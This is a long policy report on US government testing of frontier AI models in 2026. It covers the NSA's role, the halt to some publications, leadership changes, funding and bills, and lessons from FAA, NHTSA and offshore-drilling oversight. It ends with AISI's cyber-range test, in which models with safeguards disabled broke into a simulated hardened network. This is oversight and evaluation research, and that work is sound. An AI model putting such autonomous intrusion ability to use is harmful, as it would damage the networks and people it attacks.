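The 30 days come before this limited release, so the government could get a model more than 30 days before the public does. But developers can refuse to take part, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

The order does not mention the testing centre. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the tests. The NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about whether a model meets the threshold. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources.

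The law firm Ropes & Gray considers the NSA's leading role a significant choice because an intelligence agency will judge commercial products by secret criteria. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public will not get the usual chance to comment on the standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand unreleased models to an American spy agency.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's testing centre had only a minor role, according to Transformer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical questions, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their work apparently had little influence on the decision.

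Mitchell reports in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that Anthropic later said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought much better of the safeguards than the export controls implied. But this is the company's account of the testers' conclusions, and the centre could have settled the matter by publishing its findings.

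Even senators could not tell who was in charge. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent in August, five Democrats asked the administration which agencies evaluate a model's risks and which decide on restrictions, listing the testing centre, the NSA, CISA and several others as possibilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already reported a clash between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

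### The partial halt to publication

On 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. The newspaper named Cairncross as one of those responsible. Its unnamed sources linked the decision to concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing and share its results within the government.

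A White House spokeswoman did not deny the instruction, and told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. No official has published the instruction.

The general risk of helping attackers was one argument for a pause. Another was that the NSA and its partners had 60 days to design their classified tests, and until they finished, the centre could not be sure whether a result it published in June would count as secret in August.

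Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed but objected to the halt. He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. His office's letter asked the White House to let the NSA and the centre work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". This request is modest because it lets security officials decide what is possible.

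The halt was narrower than many accounts suggest. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But in July CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CAISI also evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a report that must date from 17 July or later because it includes a market value from that day. NIST has since posted material on Z.ai's next model, advice on responding to incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

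All the model evaluations in that list are of Chinese models. One explanation is that the centre gets unreleased American models under confidential agreements. Even before June, it had published only a small part of its 40 or more evaluations. Another is that the administration may prefer not to publicise weaknesses in American products while promoting them abroad. The government has not explained the pattern, and both explanations fit it.

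Khanna also cites reports that the centre's recent evaluations of Chinese models leave out censorship and propaganda, which the DeepSeek report covered. Fear of helping attackers cannot explain the omission, because a finding that a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square is no help in breaking into a network. The centre has few staff and may have left the subject out to save time, but it is one of the few that Trump's plan specifically required it to study.

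### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Raman had run NIST for only three weeks.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman announced him as the next director and praised his scientific leadership. In his letter, Khanna refers to reports that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence is much weaker for Fall. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but still had not done so by early November.

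By 12 October the centre had its present name, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The change is a poor guide to the centre's work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

A change in who supervises the centre's staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would be around the time of Burns's removal.

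In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions, so the exact arrangement is uncertain, but another report, which relied on a serving White House official, describes the same general change.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out the policy. The critics' best evidence is reports that Cairncross told the centre's staff to stop publishing and that they will answer to him.

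Others think the centre will gain influence and perhaps money. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. That argument is plausible, given that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June with little input from its own testers. Two days after Fall's resignation became public, Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

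A testing body can move closer to the head of government and keep publishing research, as the UK's AISI has done since it joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026. But ministers announced that move openly, and AISI had funding planned for several years. The American change is informal, so Congress has no document to examine and staff have no written guarantee that they can publish. By November the US centre had received no extra money.

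### The 2027 budget and the bills in Congress

The administration asked Congress to increase the centre's funding to $27 million for 2027, according to the Institute for Progress. That includes an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. Officials drew up the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5 made the government pay more attention to cyber attacks.

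The centre has probably not received the increase. In July the US House passed the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a stopgap that continues existing projects. Stopgaps normally keep spending at the previous year's rate, and in November ABC News still reported the centre's annual allocation as $10 million. Its resources may have fallen, because the one-off loan that added about $5 million a year covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

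The Commerce Department could have found more money for the centre without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that managers can move roughly 70 per cent of it between projects. Shifting 2 per cent of that flexible money would give the centre about $15 million more, more than doubling its budget. The centre's low funding therefore also reflects the priorities of officials at NIST and the Commerce Department.

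Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put the centre into law:

| Proposal | What it would do for the centre | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish it within NIST with $20 million a year | House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Establish it in the Commerce Department with $100 million a year for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
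| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Authorise it to develop voluntary standards and tests with industry | Referred to the Senate commerce committee on 26 February 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Establish it as part of a wider AI bill | Drafted in April 2026 |

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. FedScoop described the Great American AI Act when it came out, and Transformer reports that most Democrats did not support it because of a clause overriding state AI laws. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) covered the Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell. The fourth bill, *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), is from a Democrat.

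None of the four bills had become law by the November 2026 elections. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in June that she would have supported raising the centre's funding to $100 million. A new bill could therefore be more generous, but it would still need Trump's signature.

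H.R. 9363, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would fix only some of the problems of 2026. It would require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and let the director send findings straight to the National Security Council. Those rules might have given Fall a voice in the decision about Anthropic.

The bill would not have protected Burns, because the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the bill does not restrict dismissal. It also would not have prevented the halt to publication. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, and a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to defy an order not to publish. Congress could strengthen the bill by giving the director a fixed term and requiring a public summary of each evaluation, with classified details removed.

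### What low funding and political control each cost the centre

The Institute for Progress recommends that the centre receive $84 million a year, and a useful test is whether each setback would still have happened with that funding.

| Setback | What is on the record | What rests on unnamed sources | Would more money have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few testers and too little computing | $10 million a year from Congress | Exact staff numbers | Yes |
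| Loss of Burns | Commerce appointed Fall instead | Who removed Burns and why | No |
| Halt to some publications | Later model evaluations are of Chinese models | The instruction and the reasons for it | No |
| Little influence on the Anthropic decision | Commerce imposed and lifted the controls | The centre's part in the decision | Probably not |
| No permanent director since July | Fall resigned and Raman is acting head | Whether Fall's job was always temporary | Perhaps |

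Low funding limits how many models the centre can test and how thoroughly. It probably also helps explain why developers credit AISI, which has several times the staff and budget, with finding more weaknesses. The centre's technical team was still strong in July 2026, despite Burns's removal in April. Transformer reported that month that people in Washington widely considered the team some of the best talent in the government. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety.

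The centre lost Burns and some of its freedom to publish because of political control. That control also explains most of the centre's weakness in June, when officials with access to the president settled a technical dispute largely among themselves. The director's post is probably empty because of both pay and politics. A higher salary would attract more candidates, but anyone considering the job also knows what happened to Burns.

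## What happened when regulators relied on industry engineers and contractors

A regulator with too few experts has to rely on engineers it doesn't employ. The US regulators of aircraft, cars and offshore oil wells did so for years, and official inquiries later examined where this reliance had gone wrong.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has relied on delegation, in which manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf.

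The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, and each dealt directly with an FAA official. By 2009 it was appointing whole companies instead, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing then chose about 1,500 of its own employees as "authorized representatives" of the FAA. Boeing paid and supervised them, and most of their questions went through Boeing managers before reaching the FAA's specialists.

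This saved the FAA's specialists time but gave the representatives less reason to think like regulators. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for not deciding as the FAA would.

The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and have its own staff review anything new or critical to safety, but it didn't stick to this with the 737 MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

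### The software behind the 737 MAX crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

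In October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of a Lion Air flight down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after four activations. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Several of Boeing's representatives had seen signs of trouble years earlier. The table follows the House committee's account.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
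|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, although four representatives later knew of the test |
| 2013 | Engineers agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training | No sign that the representative who approved this told the FAA |
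| 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed | FAA test pilots knew, but the office that oversaw Boeing and the group that set pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations | Nothing |

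Federal guidelines assume a pilot will respond to such a problem within four seconds, so the 2012 test alone should have made a regulator doubt the design. But no rule required Boeing to share the result.

Hours after the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA group that agreed did not know the system had become more powerful. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS.

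### Too few engineers, and too little information

The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff in 2019, according to an international panel of aviation regulators. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and there were about 60 Boeing representatives for every FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The panel concluded that the FAA could not independently assess how well Boeing had checked MCAS.

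The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks that FAA specialists who knew all the details would probably have realised that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. The committee made this judgement with hindsight, but three years before the first crash, a Boeing representative had spotted the danger of relying on one sensor.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's independent Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that FAA engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and supervise Boeing. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed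 the established process, so enforcing the existing rules more strictly would probably not have prevented the crashes.

The representatives' position at Boeing discouraged them from speaking up. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

More engineers would not have solved every problem at the FAA. Its managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. The FAA had the expertise it needed for that decision, but its leaders accepted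 too much risk.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's delegation since then

Congress reformed delegation in December 2020, and most of its changes addressed things the FAA had not known. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects as a representative, and it can fine a company for interfering with representatives' work. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

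The law could not quickly give the FAA the engineers it needed for this work. Two months after the law passed, the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In May 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to see improvements first, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

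The FAA continued to have trouble sharing information internally. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that FAA managers had moved to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing that colleagues were investigating complaints of undue pressure at the company.

The FAA has since let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which give final confirmation that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft. According to the FAA (2026), eight months of data showed that Boeing's results were comparable to its own, so in July 2026 it let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing's wider delegation from the FAA runs until 2028.

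This trial is a better argument for delegation than an assurance that Boeing has improved. But Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks they were responsible for, and the FAA announced the result without publishing the data. The trial also tested whether Boeing could spot faults in finished aircraft, whereas the problem with MCAS was a design flaw that even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

The inspector general's office is still worried about both the FAA's staffing and its supervision of manufacturers. The office's deputy head told Congress in March 2026 that a shortage of inspectors made it hard to complete all the required inspections and keep institutional knowledge (Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026)). In November the office began an audit of how the FAA supervises manufacturers and suppliers. It cited a January 2024 accident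 in which a panel blew out of a MAX in mid-air because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted it properly (Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026)).

### Why the road-safety regulator called in NASA

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, could not determine on its own whether faulty software had made some Toyotas accelerate unexpectedly. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers whose cars had sped up without warning blamed the electronics instead. In these cars, the pedal sends a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle, so a software fault could in theory make the car accelerate.

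Henry Waxman, who led a House investigation, said NHTSA officials had told his staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The Transportation Department disputed this, but NHTSA lacked the specialists to examine Toyota's code. In March 2010, under pressure from Congress, the department asked NASA for help.

NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the inquiry. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software, and the company let them read its confidential code at its offices. They also tested the circuits and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. NHTSA's staff tested cars at their research centre in Ohio to find out whether faults that seemed possible in theory could occur on the road.

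"NASA found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations," its principal engineer, Michael Kirsch, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement. The joint inquiry found no mechanical causes beyond the trapped and sticking pedals. But NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) warned that the lack of proof did not mean Toyota's system was free of faults, because the system was too complex for any realistic amount of testing to rule them all out.

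Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions. The complaint had some merit, since Toyota's code was secret and other engineers could not repeat the analysis.

A court case in Oklahoma raised further doubts in 2013. Michael Barr, a software expert working for the victims of a crash, had studied Toyota's code for much longer than NASA had. He testified that certain memory faults could make a car accelerate. He also said that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that a chip in the 2005 Camry protected its memory against such faults. The jury found Toyota liable. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash, and Barr was a paid witness, so the verdict does not prove NASA wrong. But if Barr was right about the chip,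 even NASA's engineers had relied on the company for a crucial fact.

In 2012 the National Academies judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but found it troubling that the regulator had needed so much help from NASA to answer questions about electronics convincingly. They recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of outside experts and review what skills its own staff needed. They considered it unrealistic for the agency to hire a specialist in every technology because the field changes so quickly.

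Borrowing NASA's engineers was a success by the standards of these cases. The regulator got a credible answer within a year, from people who didn't depend on the car industry for their pay. But it had to arrange the help during a crisis, and most of the expertise left with NASA when the project ended.

### Offshore inspectors before the Deepwater Horizon disaster

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had fewer resources and a worse conflict of interest. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started one of the largest oil spills in history. A presidential commission examined the accident and the agency in *Deep Water* (2011).

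The commission found that the Minerals Management Service could not match the oil industry's pay, and that its staff and skills had not kept pace as companies drilled in deeper water. Its Gulf region had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities. Unlike inspectors of oil wells on federal land, they did not have to pass a certification exam, and nearly half of those surveyed did not think they had received enough training. Some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Inspectors who rely on such explanations can check that the paperwork is complete, but they are unlikely to notice when an explanation is wrong.

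The regulator's permit staff had a similar problem. Days before the explosion, BP asked to change its procedure for temporarily closing the well. The new plan placed a cement plug unusually deep, which meant removing more of the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas. The Minerals Management Service approved the change the same day, after what the commission called a cursory review. The agency's rules also did not require the pressure test that the crew misread on the evening of the explosion. An experienced drilling engineer with time to study the plan might have questioned it, although the crew could still have misread the test.

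The regulator also depended on industry for its rules, adopting many technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for oil companies. The commission concluded that weak industry standards had weakened federal regulation. The agency's revenue targets made matters worse, because the officials responsible for safety worked for the same agency that leased the seabed and collected billions of dollars in royalties.

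The Interior Department split up the Minerals Management Service to remove this conflict. A revenue office took over collecting royalties in October 2010, and a year later one bureau took charge of leasing and another of safety. Congress also let the department pay petroleum engineers and some other specialists up to 25 per cent more than the normal federal pay scale.

The split gave the safety bureau a clearer purpose, but not the skills it needed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The commission had recommended going further and creating an independent safety agency, funded by industry fees and led by a technically qualified head with a fixed term.

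### Aviation's safety record under delegation

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so inquiries reveal little about how often delegation works. The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety of American airlines, which had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. The rate of deaths per passenger had fallen by 95 per cent in two decades, while manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work. In 2018 four American manufacturers handled about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

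That record makes it hard to argue that delegation is inherently reckless. A company's engineers know its designs better than any official can, and most of them want to build safe aircraft. The FAA has also had decades of accident reports to help it improve its rules, so its engineers and Boeing's usually agree on what makes a wing or engine safe.

But flights are a misleading measure of how well the FAA approves designs. Airlines fly each design millions of times, and their safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The FAA approves few new airliners, and regulators grounded two of Boeing's, the 787 and the MAX, over safety problems. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so they don't count in the American figures. The record is therefore strong evidence for delegating checks of familiar technology, but much weaker evidence for delegating checks of new technology.

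### National laboratories as long-term contractors

Contractors can also keep the expertise a government needs available for decades. They run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, an arrangement that dates from the Second World War, when the University of California managed Los Alamos for the atomic bomb project. The government owns the sites and equipment and decides what work it wants done. The contractor employs the scientists, who mostly keep their jobs when a different contractor takes over.

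Most of these laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category that gives them unusual access to government data, including secrets. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies for work. The government can sign contracts with them for five years at a time and renew them, so their scientists can specialise in problems that no commercial client would pay them to study.

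The nuclear weapons laboratories use rivalry as a further check. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design weapons and review each other's work. Every year, their directors and the head of a third laboratory, Sandia, must each assess for the government whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and these assessments go to the president.

A non-profit contractor can criticise the agency that pays it. MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, reported harsh criticism from the agency's safety staff in a 2020 survey. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to going "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". More than half of respondents said the agency had too few people and resources for safety. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the unhappiest may be overrepresented, but MITRE still reported their views.

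The Energy Department's laboratories show that governments can keep scientific expertise outside the civil service, but the contractors who run them still need capable government supervisors. The Government Accountability Office has listed the department's management of contractors as high risk since 1990. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with the wrong absorbent, and the repository stopped accepting waste for almost three years.

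### What separated the successes from the failures

| | 737 MAX | Toyota inquiry | Deepwater Horizon | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone challenge the outside experts? | Barely: 24 FAA engineers for about 1,500 representatives | Partly: NHTSA ran its own car tests | Rarely: many inspectors lacked training | Yes, in weapons work: rival laboratories |
| Did the checkers see the raw data? | No, they missed key tests and a redesign | Mostly, including the software | Often relied on company explanations | Yes, including classified data |
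| Who paid the outside experts? | Boeing | The government | Oil companies | The government |
| Did they have other work to fall back on? | No, Boeing was their employer | Yes, NASA's own programmes | Little outside the oil industry | Little, but they have long contracts |

In the two arrangements that worked best, the regulated company didn't pay the experts. That mattered more than whether the experts had other clients. National laboratories depend almost entirely on one client and still keep their independence, because that client is the government and their contracts are long. An auditor with six clients in the industry it audits could be less independent than a laboratory with one client outside that industry.

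A publicly funded review can still fail if it lacks data. NASA had no financial reason to favour Toyota, but Barr's testimony suggests it may have accepted a false statement about a chip. Regulators also need people who understand the data. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed but didn't tell the offices that needed to know. A regulator needs enough specialists to decide which parts of the outside work to repeat, and those specialists need to share what they know with one another.

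The number of staff a regulator needs depends on how new the technology is. A regulator with fairly few engineers can safely delegate routine checks if it checks the unfamiliar parts itself. The FAA's worst mistake on the 737 MAX was letting Boeing review a new system that could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots. A regulator's leaders also have to listen to its specialists, because more data or engineers won't help if managers overrule them to please the company.

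### Which conditions AI oversight meets

AI testing bodies meet the condition on payment better than the condition on staffing. Taxpayers fund AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office, but developers will pay their own auditors, as Boeing paid its representatives.

| Condition | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | Auditors hired by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough staff to challenge a developer | In its main fields | In a few fields | Doubtful | Not yet known |
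| Access to raw data | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it by law | Depends on the contract |
| Developers do not pay | Mostly met | Mostly met | Met | Not met |
| Can afford to lose a developer's goodwill | No, it could lose access | No, it could lose access | Yes, in law | Probably not |

The FAA's 24 engineers were too few to oversee one manufacturer. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, or about 17 for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. CAISI's budget pays for fewer than five per company. AI testers need fewer people per product than the FAA does because they don't have to approve every component. But almost everything they examine is new, and delegation in aviation failed on new technology. AI testers also don't have decades of accident reports to guide them.

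Access is the weakest condition in the UK and the US, where it still depends on developers' consent. A developer could also repeat Boeing's mistake of changing a product after the regulator has looked at it, and a government test result may no longer apply if the company then trains the model further or alters its safeguards. Governments should therefore require developers to report significant changes before release, as Congress did for aircraft systems after the MAX crashes, and testers should repeat the tests that the changes could affect.

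The EU AI Office's reporting channels and California's whistleblower protections give AI developers' employees better ways to warn officials than Boeing's representatives had. But employees have to recognise the danger first, and Boeing's experience suggests that colleagues may talk them out of their concern before they report it.

A national laboratory for AI testing could meet most of these conditions and ease the pay problem. The US government reimburses contractors for individual salaries of more than $600,000, above the $400,000 limit on its special pay for critical posts. A non-profit could run the laboratory on a five-year contract that banned it from taking money from developers, and its testers could work there for decades without joining the civil service.

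The laboratory would still need annual funding from Congress and a law or agreement giving it access to models. CAISI would also have to keep enough specialists to assign the laboratory's work and challenge its conclusions. Creating a new laboratory would probably take years, so starting a team at an existing one, where weapons scientists already have the necessary clearances, would be the quickest way to try the idea.

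## How government, contractor and developer-provided AI tests compare

How much a tester can learn about a frontier model depends on the tester's skill and on how much access the developer gives. In the second half of 2026, AISI, the data company Scale AI and the non-profit METR each published work on frontier models, with very different levels of access. Their results give a rough idea of what a government gets when it tests models itself, works with a company, or relies on an independent group invited by a developer.

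### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester uses the same public interface as any customer. The tester doesn't need permission, and the results describe the product people use. But the model is already on sale, and its safeguards hide some of its abilities. The developer also receives all the test questions and could train its next model on them to raise its scores.

According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week later. Four days is too short to design a serious test, so early access mainly helps a body that has already built its tests.

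At the next level, the developer also switches off some safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who had got past them. AISI works this way in its cyber tests. Officials learn little from the results about how the public version behaves, but they do learn how much depends on the safeguards working.

Internal records provide more evidence, including logs of what a company's agents did, the model's written reasoning and details of its training. These records matter more now that developers use powerful models internally for months before releasing them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development. A test in the last week before release comes too late to catch those risks.

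A copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, gives testers the most complete access. They can run the model on government computers without the developer seeing their questions, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and examine its inner workings. Companies that publish their weights give this access to everyone. No testing body has announced that it holds the weights of a closed frontier model. A copy in a government building would give foreign spies another target.

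| Level of access | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Its powers cover models on the EU market | Not part of the investigation |
| Reduced safeguards | Yes, in cyber tests | Its agreements let it attack safeguards | Can request technical access | Yes, for one model |
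| Internal records | Mainly logs of its own tests | Little on public record | Can demand documents | About 1,300 agent transcripts |
| Weights | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | The law mentions source code, not weights | No |

### The terms on which developers grant access

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, but the companies have reasons to keep the US government happy. In May 2026 Axios reported that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later the White House asked OpenAI to release its new models in stages. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* points out that the request came two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI's executives said the voluntary process promised in President Trump's June order did not exist yet.

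The White House finished the framework in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It covers only closed models (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026), and officials had not said whether they would publish the details. Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards after a bad test result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open-weight models therefore need testing before release more than closed ones do.

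AISI has less influence over American companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The companies complied, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The administration reversed course in October, which the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer stance on international safety work. The episode still showed that AISI needs Washington's consent as well as the developers'.

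The AI Act gives the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, a legal right to access models for evaluation. It can use a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. WSGR Data Advisor warns developers that they can be fined for inaccurate answers as well as refusals. Despite the right to access, a developer could provide its programming interface but argue for months over whether the office also needs a version without safeguards. Officials who have run such evaluations would know whether they need that version.

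### AISI's hardest cyber test

AISI's most impressive recent work is Zero Energy, a cyber range, or imitation company network, that a model has to break into without human help. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weakness for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy deliberately included none and used many of the defences that experts recommend.

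| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs could still mean a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

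AISI published the limits of this result. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results do not reflect what the public can do with these models.

AISI concluded that the test supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Because the test used one simulated network, it provides decent evidence of the second ability but hardly any of the first.

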